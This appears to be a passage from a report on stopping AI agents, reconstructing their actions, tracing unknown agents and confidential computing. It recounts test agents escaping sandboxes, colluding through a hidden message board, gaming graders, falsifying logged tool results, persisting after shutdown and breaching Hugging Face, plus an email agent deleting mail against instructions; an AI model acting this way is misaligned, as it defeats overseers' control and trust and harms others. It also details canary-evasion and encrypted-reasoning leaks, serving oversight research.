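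When the provider hosts execution, the deployer can ask the service to end the session but depends on the provider to kill a stuck process. A deployer with a self-hosted sandbox can shut down the worker or cut its connection to stop the tools without waiting for Anthropic.

An agent is easier to confine and stop if it has its own credentials. Cowork's VM gets a separate token with limited permissions for each session, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's login. If an agent shares its user's password, cutting off the agent's access also locks out the user.

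### How long a revoked key keeps working

Suppose an agent contacts a company's database every five seconds, and an administrator revokes its key just after one call. If the database checks the key on every request, the next call and all later ones fail. Anthropic checks keys on every request for self-hosted sandboxes. A command already running on the customer's machine can still finish, but the worker can't use the revoked key to report the result.

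Other systems issue a token that remains valid for a fixed period, and the database accepts it without checking whether anyone has revoked it. If the administrator revokes a token with a full hour left, an agent that makes one call every five seconds can make 3,600 ÷ 5 = 720 more calls. If the administrator revokes it at a random point in that hour, the average is about 360. A five-minute token would allow at most 60, though the administrator must also stop the agent from renewing it.

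A deployer can find out which kind of key it has by revoking one during a test and counting the calls that still succeed. The test should include the time people take to notice a problem and decide what to do, because that time is often much longer than a token's lifetime.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran the models, loops, sandboxes and logs itself, so it could use all six methods on its own machines. The incident shows how well a provider with nearly all of these powers used them.

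The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off many of the safeguards that its customers' agents have. OpenAI later found that the instructions and agent loop it uses in production could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer, so the incident is better evidence about its oversight of research than about Codex.

The first signs came two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent left a note in a shared store of software packages asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. Green (2026) writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that the team did nothing in response, and OpenAI doesn't describe any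 action the team took.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the store as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

The agents' traffic crashed the store on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. But the people leading the response did not know about the message board or its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI rebuilt the store with tighter rules and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had regained internet access and built a new message board.

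The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, while OpenAI was still unaware of the attack. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the roughly five and a half hours between, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud credential store and took control of a research cluster. An agent making one call every five seconds could have made about 4,000 calls in that time. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents and informed Hugging Face.

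After the tests were stopped, responders still had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 parts of the store that the agents had used for messages. They did this in the early hours of 20 July. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the main model's family, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version.

Earlier agents left behind material that was still dangerous after the agents stopped. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access to the store. Agents had also put a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Even if OpenAI had ended every session, that program could have stayed on the servers.

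### What METR found

OpenAI invited METR, an independent AI evaluator, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

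Isolation between agents mattered because the agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Some also set up programs that would send information to the message board after the agent that wrote them had finished, so ending an agent's session didn't end its contribution to the group.

In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had also made the record show a false result for at least one tool call. The cases METR found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden cases. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. But METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, so either the two accounts describe different logs or one of them is wrong.

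Many agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, which slowed the attack, and METR also couldn't explain why. METR focused on 7 to 13 July and did not assess OpenAI's response, so the account of what staff knew and decided comes mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI hired outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its key findings.

### OpenAI's new rules for stopping

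OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. It believes its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the comparison favors them.

An earlier alert might not have been enough, because on 27 June staff had an alert, identified the right test and let it continue. The more important change is therefore probably the new rule that responders should pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Pausing a test usually wastes only time and computing power, so OpenAI can tolerate many unnecessary pauses.

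OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding a problem. If both steps take the full time, an agent can run for an hour before anyone pauses it, long enough to make 720 calls at one every five seconds. OpenAI is building tools to stop tests automatically if staff don't respond, and plans full automation for severe cases.

The new rules haven't prevented every escape. Green reports that in September, OpenAI caught an agent contacting a chatbot outside its sandbox, and this time the company paused further training of its latest internal model. Better confinement is still necessary, because even a quick decision to stop comes after the agent has acted.

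### The agent that deleted a researcher's email

The opposite problem arose in a much smaller case in February 2026, when Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, knew at once that an agent had to stop but couldn't stop it remotely. Yue was running OpenClaw, an agent that handles email and other personal tasks, on a Mac mini and controlling it from a phone.

Yue asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for approval before acting. It started clearing the inbox instead. According to Tom's Hardware, Yue twice told it to stop, in different words, then ran to the computer and killed the processes. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of the chat in which the agent calls one of its commands a "nuclear option" for removing older mail.

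Yue called it a "rookie mistake", according to Ahmed (2026) in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. The agent had behaved well on a small test inbox, but the real one was too large. The loop had apparently summarised the earlier conversation to make room, and the instruction to wait was lost. An instruction in the conversation is therefore a weak safeguard, whereas permission to read email but not delete it would have survived any summary.

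This case is well documented by the standards of personal agents, because the main facts come from Yue's own posts and screenshots. The size of the loss is less certain, because the figure of hundreds of emails in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) appears in an AI-generated summary.

A message telling an agent to stop works reliably only if the loop treats it as a command. If the loop passes it to the model as ordinary text, the model may read it too late or ignore it. OpenClaw's documentation now lists phrases that abort a run when the user sends one as the whole message, including "stop" and "please stop". Stopping background processes takes a separate command, which the user has to ask the agent to run, so the user can't rely on it when the agent has stopped following instructions.

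Yue might have been able to use the phone to stop the deletions by revoking the agent's access to the email account, or to prevent its next decision by cancelling the key it used to call the model. Anyone who leaves an agent running at home or in an office should set up at least one such method beforehand and test it from the device they will have with them.

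## Reconstructing what an agent did and whose it was

Once someone has stopped an agent, they have to work out what it did and, if it belonged to a stranger, whose it was. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's staff could reconstruct the intruder's actions from their own records. But as Chocron, Gressel and colleagues point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), the attack traffic gave them no standard way to identify OpenAI as the company responsible.

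### What an investigator needs

A full reconstruction needs several records, usually from more than one machine:

- Prompts, including the documents the agent read, show what people or attackers told it to do.
- The model version shows which model chose each action, which may not be the one the loop asked for.
- Tool calls and results show what the agent requested and what came back.
- Approvals show whether a person, an automatic reviewer or a standing rule allowed an action.
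- Network decisions show which connections a proxy allowed or refused.
- System events show which programs ran, which files they opened and which servers they contacted.

The investigator also has to correct for differences between the clocks that timestamped these records. Suppose a programmer asks Codex, running on a laptop, to update a project's packages, and one package contains a malicious script. The company later finds that a file of customer addresses has gone to an unknown server. OpenAI has kept its log of the session, but the laptop's clock runs 90 seconds ahead of OpenAI's, so the investigator has to subtract 90 seconds from the laptop's timestamps before comparing the two records.

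| OpenAI's clock | OpenAI's log | Laptop's clock | Laptop's system log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:10 | Session 7F: user asks for an update, model requests an install command | 10:03:40 | Codex connects to OpenAI |
| 10:02:14 | Nothing | 10:03:44 | Process 410, the installer, starts |
| 10:02:31 | Nothing | 10:04:01 | Process 415, which the installer started, opens the customer file |
| 10:02:33 | Nothing | 10:04:03 | Process 415 sends 2 MB to an unknown server |
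| 10:02:40 | Session 7F: result reads "packages updated", model writes a closing message | 10:04:10 | Codex connects to OpenAI |

OpenAI's log shows why the installer ran but doesn't record the upload. The laptop's log records the upload but not the request, so the programmer may appear to have run the installer by hand. An investigator who didn't correct the clocks would place the upload 83 seconds after the session ended, and might wrongly clear the agent. Both logs record the connections to OpenAI, so the investigator can compare those timestamps to find the 90-second difference between the clocks.

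A shared ID links two records more reliably than timestamps do. Codex can export its own record of a session, and every event in it carries a conversation ID, the program's version and the model's name, according to *Codex CLI Observability* (2026), a guide on a personal blog. If OpenAI's log carries the same ID, the investigator can match the two records of session 7F even when many sessions overlap. Anthropic says Claude Code has a similar feature, off by default, that links each prompt to the model requests and tool runs it triggers.

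The operating system's log may not include these numbers. The investigator may still have to compare times and command text to connect the install command to process 415. A deployer that writes its own loop can avoid this by logging the process number next to the session number.

### What the products record

A company that buys Claude Managed Agents through the Claude Platform on AWS can have a second record in AWS's CloudTrail, in addition to the session log that Anthropic keeps. According to AWS's *Monitoring and logging*, CloudTrail by default covers only operations on workspaces and the vaults that hold credentials. The customer has to turn on logging for model calls and agent sessions, and pays extra for it, so an investigator who finds no agent sessions in CloudTrail can't conclude that no agent ran.

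Each response on this platform includes two request IDs, one from AWS and one from Anthropic. The customer's program should save both, because CloudTrail indexes the AWS ID and Anthropic's support staff use the Anthropic ID. According to AWS's page, Anthropic also recommends keeping records of at least the last 30 days of activity.

Codex's telemetry export helps establish what the agent was permitted to do. The event at the start of a session records the approval policy, the sandbox settings and the connected tool servers. Later events record whether Codex allowed each tool call and where that decision came from. OpenAI also lists events for connections that the network proxy allowed or blocked.

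A user who wants to hide something may be able to turn this export off. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026) warns that administrators usually set it up through a file of defaults, which users can override during a session. PromptArmor, a security company, suggests adding a hook, a small program that runs at set points in a session, through a separate file of requirements that users can't override. But Codex continues without the requirements if it can't find a valid copy of them.

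Codex cloud sends no telemetry from the user's device, so companies depend on OpenAI's compliance export instead. Speakeasy's *OpenAI Compliance Logs* says this export arrives after the event, too late to block anything.

Anthropic offers a comparable export through its Compliance API, which lets a company's security and legal staff download records of employees' use. By August 2026, a beta for Enterprise customers covered Cowork and Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. Administrators can download a transcript of each session with the user's verified email address, message numbers and times. Anthropic hosts these transcripts, so a customer's investigators may find a copy of a Claude Code session even if someone has wiped the laptop.

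The beta leaves out Claude Code on the web and any session that runs through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic's list of what the export contains includes tool calls to the web and to Model Context Protocol servers but not shell commands. A company that depends on the export should run a harmless shell command and check whether it appears there.

### Whether OpenAI's export covers local Codex use

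On 3 May 2026, PromptArmor reported that OpenAI's Compliance API didn't cover Codex on users' own computers, quoting OpenAI's statement that "Usage in local environments is not available". This would have been a serious gap, because an employer could have exported records of cloud tasks while missing everything Codex did on programmers' laptops.

PromptArmor's report is now out of date. As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* states that the Compliance API includes local use through the command line and code editors. The change may have come soon after the report. On 8 May, OpenAI wrote that it requires its employees to sign in to Codex through ChatGPT, and that this makes their Codex activity available in its compliance logs.

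Whether a Codex session appears in a company's export from OpenAI depends on how the employee signed in. According to OpenAI's *Governance* page, as of May, the export excludes sessions that use an API key, which developers use to pay for model calls directly. Sessions through Amazon Bedrock presumably don't appear either, because the requests never reach OpenAI's service. OpenAI's *Use Codex with Amazon Bedrock* refers customers to AWS for the server logs of those sessions. A company that wants one complete export should therefore force employees to sign in through its ChatGPT workspace, as OpenAI does.

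The export is also an incomplete log of the session. The *Governance* page lists prompts, responses, the user, the time, the model and the amount of text processed, but not the output of commands. OpenAI keeps these records for up to 30 days, so a company that discovers a problem after six weeks will have them only if it downloaded them earlier.

### Who can change the records

The table compares the main records, as the companies and PromptArmor described them between May and December 2026.

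| Record | Main contents | Main gaps | Who could alter, delete or turn it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local log of Codex or Claude Code | Messages, tool calls, results | Actions that programs don't report | The user, and programs with the user's rights |
| Codex telemetry | Approvals, excerpts of results, network decisions | Prompt text unless turned on; Codex cloud | The user, unless administrators prevent it; whoever runs the receiving server |
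| OpenAI's compliance export | Prompts, responses, user, time, model | API-key and Bedrock sessions; command output not listed | OpenAI; the company, for copies it downloads |
| Anthropic's compliance export | Prompts, responses, some tool activity, user, time | Claude Code on the web; sessions through cloud companies | Anthropic; the company, for copies it downloads |
| Managed Agents session log | Model calls, tool calls, results | Actions that tools don't report | Anthropic; the customer, who can delete sessions |
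| CloudTrail | Requests to the service and their numbers | Model calls and sessions unless turned on | Administrators of the customer's AWS account |

A local log is weakest as evidence against the laptop's owner, who can edit it. It may also be weak evidence against the agent, since an agent working outside its sandbox can edit any file its user can. This is a practical concern, because METR found that OpenAI's test agents had falsified some tool results. Sending a record of each event to another machine as it happens protects the records already sent.

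Append-only storage allows new records but not changes to old ones. OpenAI says it moved its compliance records to append-only files in December 2025. But because OpenAI runs the storage, customers have to trust it to enforce the restriction.

A company can also make tampering detectable with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. For each record *r*ᵢ, the log stores a fingerprint *h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ), calculated from the record and the previous fingerprint. If someone edits record 40, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate all the fingerprints, or delete the last few records without causing a mismatch. The company therefore needs to regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone else, who can sign it with a key that the log's keeper doesn't have.

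Signing and append-only storage can't correct a record that was false from the start, such as output invented by a compromised worker. An independent record from the system the agent acted on is better evidence. *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026) describes a product that gives each task one number and attaches it to the assignment, any approval and the result. In one test, an agent read a list of eight assets, and a receipt from the server that supplied the list matched the agent's account. Hong also traced one run on an employee-style PC from request to result and found that the local and central copies had the same fingerprint. This evidence is limited, comes from the company that makes the product, and covers only tasks that read data.

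### Why the model's reasoning may be missing

The deployer's log usually doesn't contain the model's full reasoning. Anthropic says the readable text in a Claude "thinking block" is always a summary. The block's signature field holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Some models, including Claude Mythos Preview, leave out even the summary unless the customer asks for it, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*. *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* describes a Claude Code user who opened the logs on a laptop and found a 600-character signature but no readable text.

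Older logs can contain more of a model's reasoning than newer ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. OpenAI doesn't expose its models' raw reasoning either, so Codex stores only a summary and an encrypted block.

The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) why the companies send customers text they can't read. When the server doesn't keep the conversation, the customer's program has to store the hidden reasoning and send it back, and encryption prevents the customer from reading or changing it.

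A deployer should keep these encrypted blocks. Under zero data retention, the deployer may have the only copy while the developer has the only key, so an investigator would need help from both to read the reasoning.

Green's experiments show that a block in a session's log may have come from a different session. Green spent a weekend using Codex to test the encrypted blocks that OpenAI and Anthropic return. Both companies' servers rejected altered blocks but accepted unaltered ones from other sessions, even from other accounts. In one test, a model reasoned about a social security number in the first session. Green then copied the encrypted block into a new session on a different account, and the model there produced the same number without being asked for it.

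Green infers that each company probably encrypts everyone's reasoning with a single key. Most copied blocks had no visible effect, and Green couldn't get a model to reveal anything it had been firmly told to withhold. For an investigator, it matters more that a dishonest deployer could have put a genuine block from one session into another session's log. The developer could decrypt the block, but the reasoning would explain a different run.

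The length of an encrypted block can also leak information. Green gave a model a secret and asked it to do a short calculation if a chosen bit of the secret was 0 and a long one if it was 1. The visible answers were the same, but the longer calculation produced a longer encrypted block and a slower reply. Over 80 trials, ten for each of eight bits, these differences gave Green a signal for recovering the secret. The attack requires a specially written prompt, so an ordinary log is unlikely to leak secrets this way. But a company that gives encrypted blocks to outsiders shouldn't assume they reveal nothing.

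OpenAI told Green that it couldn't reproduce the results. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its documentation. In August, Green added that a group of European researchers had turned the idea into a working attack. By September, Anthropic had begun rejecting requests from some accounts if anyone had changed the instructions, tools or messages before a thinking block. This should make it harder to move a block into an unrelated session on those accounts.

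### Finding the owner of an unknown agent

All of these records help an investigator who already knows which agent to look for. An outsider who receives threatening messages from an unknown agent, or finds one in a company network, usually doesn't know that. The outsider has a record of what the agent did, and the company running the model has a record of the account, but neither can match its record to the other's.

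Chocron and colleagues propose connecting the two with canaries, distinctive pieces of content placed where the agent will read them:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a website's abuse team, places canaries in the agent's path. It could put them in a chat reply, a web page or a file.
2. It notes when the agent reads them. It then sends a description of the canaries and a short time window to each participating company that hosts models.
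3. Each company searches the model inputs from sessions that were active in that window.
4. If it finds matches, it can contact or suspend the accounts itself, or return a ranked list to the authorised body.

The simplest canary is a unique code, such as "RMA-7T4Q19" in a customer-service message. In the tests, an ordinary text search recovered every code placed in a conversation. But the code has to survive the agent's own processing. A voice agent may mishear it, and a browsing agent may leave it out when summarising the page. Codes in file names and visible text survived better than codes in hidden parts of a page.

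An operator who wants to avoid detection can have another program rewrite everything before it reaches the model, which destroys the code. For this case, Chocron and colleagues use traits of the content itself, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. Any single trait is too common to identify a session, so the authorised body secretly picks several from a long list. A list of 30 traits has 142,506 possible sets of five. The model's host uses a trained classifier to look for the traits and reports a match if it finds enough of them.

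Chocron and colleagues tested this on artificial conversations, real web pages and an agent that attempted 15 hacking exercises. The table gives the results with five planted traits.

| Test | Traits needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewriting | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
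| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Even a low false-match rate can flag many unrelated conversations. If 10,000 conversations were active in the time window, a 1.5% rate would produce about 150 false matches alongside the correct one. For the same number of web pages, there would be about 1,060. A stricter setting for conversations, which plants nine traits and requires six to match, lowers the rate to 0.20%, or about 20 false matches, but finds only 79.0% of marked conversations.

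Chocron and colleagues sensibly present the output as a list for people to review. The authorised body could shorten the list by planting a second set of traits. If errors in the two searches were independent, a 1.5% false-match rate would leave about two innocent sessions out of 10,000 on both lists, and the guilty session would be on both about 93% of the time. But the errors may not be independent, because a long conversation with many traits could match both times.

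An operator who knows the list of traits but not the secret selection can rewrite every trait they find. This worked well against conversations with five planted traits, as the table shows. With nine, the search still found 84.7% of them, and the rewriting doubled the length of the messages and removed over a quarter of the names and numbers. In the hacking exercises, targeted rewriting cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17% with six planted traits.

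The operator can instead drop every session that contains enough of the listed traits. Those traits also occur naturally, so under the strict setting above the operator would have to abandon 84% of ordinary conversations. That would ruin a scam that depends on volume, but it might not deter someone who needs only a few successes.

These results come from a laboratory, and the conversations were artificial. The false-match rate for the hacking exercises is based on 150 sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find. The method also works only if the canary reaches the agent. This is easy if the agent answers messages, but otherwise the authorised body has to predict where the agent will go next.

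A match identifies an account, which may not belong to the culprit. If a thief is using a key stolen from a company, the search will lead to the company. The company can still revoke the key, so the match may help stop the agent before anyone knows who is behind it.

In July, Hugging Face might have been able to plant a unique code in a file that the intruders were likely to open. Because the agents were running in OpenAI's own research tests, not in a customer's account, this would have worked only if OpenAI searched its internal logs as well as its customers' sessions.

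### What an outsider can learn from public traces

A canary search requires cooperation from the company that hosts the model. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) considers what outsiders could detect without that cooperation. It draws on interviews with 14 specialists in fields such as AI security and open-source intelligence, which is the analysis of publicly available information. The paper is about signs that an AI system has escaped human control, but some of the same traces could help identify an ordinary agent.

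The study rates 12 kinds of trace by how easy they are to collect and how much they reveal. Conversations that users publish and work that goes far beyond what the task required score high on both. Public code repositories and leaked keys are easy to collect but less revealing. Activity that continues day and night at an inhuman pace is weak evidence because people and ordinary programs can easily imitate it.

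Bollinger and colleagues compare four arrangements: agents hosted in a company's cloud, agents built into an online service, hybrid agents whose parts run in different places, and fully local agents. Each leaves different traces. Outsiders can detect less from hybrid agents than from cloud-hosted ones, and least from fully local ones, probably mainly because less traffic reaches the companies that host models. The study calls this traffic the most reliable structural point for detection, because a few cloud providers host most of the strongest models.

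The study is too optimistic about who can use this traffic. It says the traffic can be monitored without privileged access, but also acknowledges that cloud and model companies are the ones that can see it. An ordinary website owner can't see which model provider a visitor's computer is contacting. Traffic to a provider also shows only that a program is using a model, as a very large number of harmless programs did by 2026.

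Bollinger and colleagues state that public information can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. No loss of control had been confirmed when they published in June, so they hadn't tested their framework on a real case, and their ratings are expert judgements rather than measured detection rates.

### Fully local agents and the cost of tracing

Both methods are weakest against a fully local agent. No outside company has a log to search for canaries, and no traffic goes to a model provider. A victim still has the agent's messages, the accounts it used and the addresses it connected from. Investigators can follow these and any payments to the operator, as they would with a human attacker. Chocron and colleagues accept that this can work for individual cases but expect it to be too slow if agents cause many incidents.

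An agent that uses an open-weight model may still be traceable, because many operators rent such models from hosting companies, which can search their logs just as OpenAI or Anthropic can. An operator can avoid this by running the model on its own hardware, but may then have to use a weaker model.

Tracing also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Companies that host models would have to keep inputs linked to accounts, at least long enough to search them, which conflicts with a strict promise of zero data retention. Chocron and colleagues suggest that briefly storing the data the classifier needs would be enough. Each search would also scan the sessions of everyone active at the time, although the authorised body would receive only the matches.

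The same method could unmask someone with good reasons to stay anonymous. A government could plant canaries on a page about official corruption and ask which accounts' agents had read it. Chocron and colleagues propose limiting requests to authorised bodies, logging every search, and having the model's host review matches through its abuse or legal process before anyone acts on them. These safeguards depend on the host being willing and able to refuse improper requests, including a government's.

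## What confidential computing hides and what it proves

A canary search works because the company that hosts a model can read its customers' inputs. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area of a machine that the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read or change. In remote attestation, the hardware also signs a statement of which software is running there, so a customer can check the software before sending anything.

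Hosts have their own reasons to want confidential computing. In the *New York Times* copyright case, OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats, and a company can't hand over text it has no means of reading.

### How a prompt reaches a protected machine

Suppose a law firm wants a model on a rented server to review a draft merger contract. Details differ between chips, but the sequence is roughly this:

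1. The server starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that never leaves the processor, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data.
2. As each piece of software loads, the hardware adds it to a running fingerprint that works like the chained fingerprints of a tamper-evident log. The final value, called the measurement, changes if any piece changes.
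3. The software inside creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the public key and a random number that the law firm's program has just sent.
4. The law firm's program checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the random number is its own, that the chip's firmware is recent enough and that the measurement matches a published one.
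5. If everything matches, the program encrypts the contract so that only the private key inside the protected machine can unlock it, and sends it.
6. The software decrypts the contract inside the protected area, runs the model and encrypts the answer for the law firm.
7. The software erases the text and the session's keys. The law firm can't watch this happen. It knows only that the measured software contains instructions to erase them.

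The random number in step 3 prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. The security company Trail of Bits found that Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp, lacked this protection. An attacker who had extracted a key from a machine could have impersonated that machine indefinitely. Meta has since fixed the flaw.

The measurement in step 4 is useful only if someone can connect it to source code. That requires a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published code gets exactly the same program and therefore the same fingerprint. Without one, the law firm can confirm that the server runs the approved version but can't find out what the approved version does.

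Few users will ever read an attestation report, so it matters which program checks it and who controls the list of accepted measurements. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes how a small company handles this for its journaling app. The app checks signed evidence from the AMD processor, the Nvidia graphics chip and a virtual TPM, which records what the machine loaded when it started. If any check fails, the app sends nothing. The accepted measurements are part of the open-source release on the user's device, so the company can't change them without publicly releasing a new version.

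### What the graphics processor adds

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. If a TEE covered only the central processor, it would have to pass the decrypted contract to an unprotected GPU. Nvidia's H100, a GPU with a confidential mode, shipped in 2023, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

In confidential computing mode, the GPU becomes part of the protected area. It blocks the host from reading its memory, exchanges encrypted data with the confidential virtual machine, and signs its own evidence about its firmware. The client has to rely on two manufacturers, and on the virtual machine to connect the right GPU to the right session. If a model is spread over eight GPUs, all eight and the links between them need protection.

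### Hiding data, hiding weights and proving that a monitor ran

Companies use the same hardware for three purposes, and a system can achieve one without the others.

| Aim | Who should check the attestation | What the check has to cover | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide user data from the host | The customer's program | All software that handles the decrypted text | The approved software leaks the text |
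| Hide model weights from the host | The developer, before releasing the key to the weights | The software that loads and runs the model | An attacker infers the weights from patterns in encrypted memory |
| Prove to an outsider that a monitor ran | An auditor, regulator or customer | The monitor and the route each request takes to it | Some requests go to a different machine |

A developer could run its encrypted weights on a cloud company's servers with software that saves every prompt for the developer's staff. The cloud company couldn't copy the model, but customers would have no privacy from the developer. An open-weight model has no secret weights to protect, but a customer may still want to hide its prompts.

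The attestation in step 3 shows that a machine loaded the monitor, but not that the monitor ran. To show that the monitor checked a particular request, the software inside that machine would have to sign a receipt with fingerprints of the input and output and the monitor's decision. A hospital could then give an auditor 10,000 receipts for 10,000 requests. But if its agents had made 10,400 requests, the other 400 could have gone to an ordinary server without the auditor knowing.

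A developer could close most of this gap by combining two of the aims, releasing the key to the weights only to machines whose measurement includes the monitor. Nobody could then run that model without the monitor unless the weights leaked or the hardware protection failed. This can't work for open-weight models, because anyone can already download them.

### When the attested software is faulty

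Attestation identifies software, but it doesn't show that the software is safe. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes an example from NEAR AI, which sells inference inside TEEs. NEAR AI ran models with SGLang, an open-source program with an administrative function that can turn incoming data into running code. That function should be behind a password, but NEAR AI never set one. Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker used a second flaw to get past NEAR AI's proxy and ran malicious code.

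The TEE worked as designed and protected the software that NEAR AI had published, but that software had a security flaw. The company teemoon had reviewed every version since July and reported the missing password in August, but it missed both steps the attacker later used. Public code and attestation gave outsiders a real chance to find the problem that an ordinary server would not have given them, but they still had to recognise how serious it was.

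Another breach, at the TEE host Phala, happened because the server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The attacker also got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. The breach came to light after HD Moore, a security researcher, put fake secrets in prompts to AI hosts and watched for anyone trying to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosts, disconnected Phala, to which it had been sending 40 to 75 billion tokens a day.

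A customer's program that required valid attestation should have blocked prompts to the Phala server. Customers who go through a reseller may depend on the reseller for this check, and the reseller can introduce other weaknesses. Venice, for example, offers encrypted access to models at NEAR AI and Phala. The key for encrypting the model's answer is sent outside the encryption, and Venice's server rewrites it on every request. An insider at Venice could substitute another key and read the answers. A researcher known as KTibow reported this in November, after four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed it.

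Professional audits might have helped, but Miller knows of only one, a 2025 audit of dstack, the software that both NEAR AI and Phala build on. A company choosing such a service should therefore ask who has audited the current version and test whether its own program rejects a server with an invalid report.

### What an agent sends outside the protected area

Suppose the law firm's agent runs its loop on a lawyer's laptop. The model, inside the TEE, reads the contract and requests a web search for the company the client plans to buy. The loop decrypts the request on the laptop and sends the company's name to a search engine. The model's host still can't read the contract, but the search company has received one of the contract's most sensitive details.

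The same applies to every tool call. An email goes to the recipient's mail provider, and a database query goes to whoever runs the database. The laptop also keeps a readable session log. Private inference protects only one of an agent's five parts. This limit hurts privacy but helps oversight, because the deployer can still monitor the loop and tools even if the model's host can't read anything.

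If the developer runs the loop, the loop also needs a protected machine, because otherwise the developer decrypts the conversation there before the model receives it. The sandbox and the stored log need protection too, and each adds software for the customer to check. The host still learns some things without reading the text, such as which account sent a request, when, and roughly how long it was.

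### Systems from Apple, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or computer. Fastly and Cloudflare relay the requests so that Apple doesn't learn who sent them, provided the two companies don't collude with Apple. Apple takes X-ray and optical scans of the servers' circuit boards during manufacturing to detect tampering, and scans a sample again after installation.

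Apple's design also prevents an attacker from choosing which server handles a particular person's request. Random routing protects an agent less well than it protects someone asking one question, because an agent makes many requests. If an attacker controls one server in 1,000 and each request goes to a random server, a single question has a 0.1% chance of reaching the attacker. An agent that makes 50 separate requests has a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9% chance of reaching the attacker at least once. An agent also usually resends its history with each request, so a single request that reaches the attacker could expose much of the session.

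Google announced Private AI Compute, its equivalent of Apple's service, in November 2025. It runs on Google's own AI chips. By the end of that year, Google had published a summary of an outside audit but no source code. Apple had published parts of its code, but outsiders couldn't fully reproduce the programs that ran on its servers. Customers of either service still had to trust the company or its auditors about what the software did. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open alternative that would run on widely available server chips.

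*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a report Anthropic published with the security company Pattern Labs, covers the protection of model weights as well as user data. Confidential computing suits weights well because the developer can do the checking itself instead of relying on thousands of customers. It can withhold the key that decrypts the weights until a server proves that it is running approved software.

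OpenAI is closer to a product. On 25 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of business customers was testing a service called Private Inference. OpenAI lists it as an alpha version, with no price yet. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI is adding confidential computing capacity but hasn't set a date for general release. The hardware has to decrypt prompts to run the model on them, although Faisal writes that they stay encrypted during processing. The protection is meant to stop anyone outside the hardware from reading the decrypted text.

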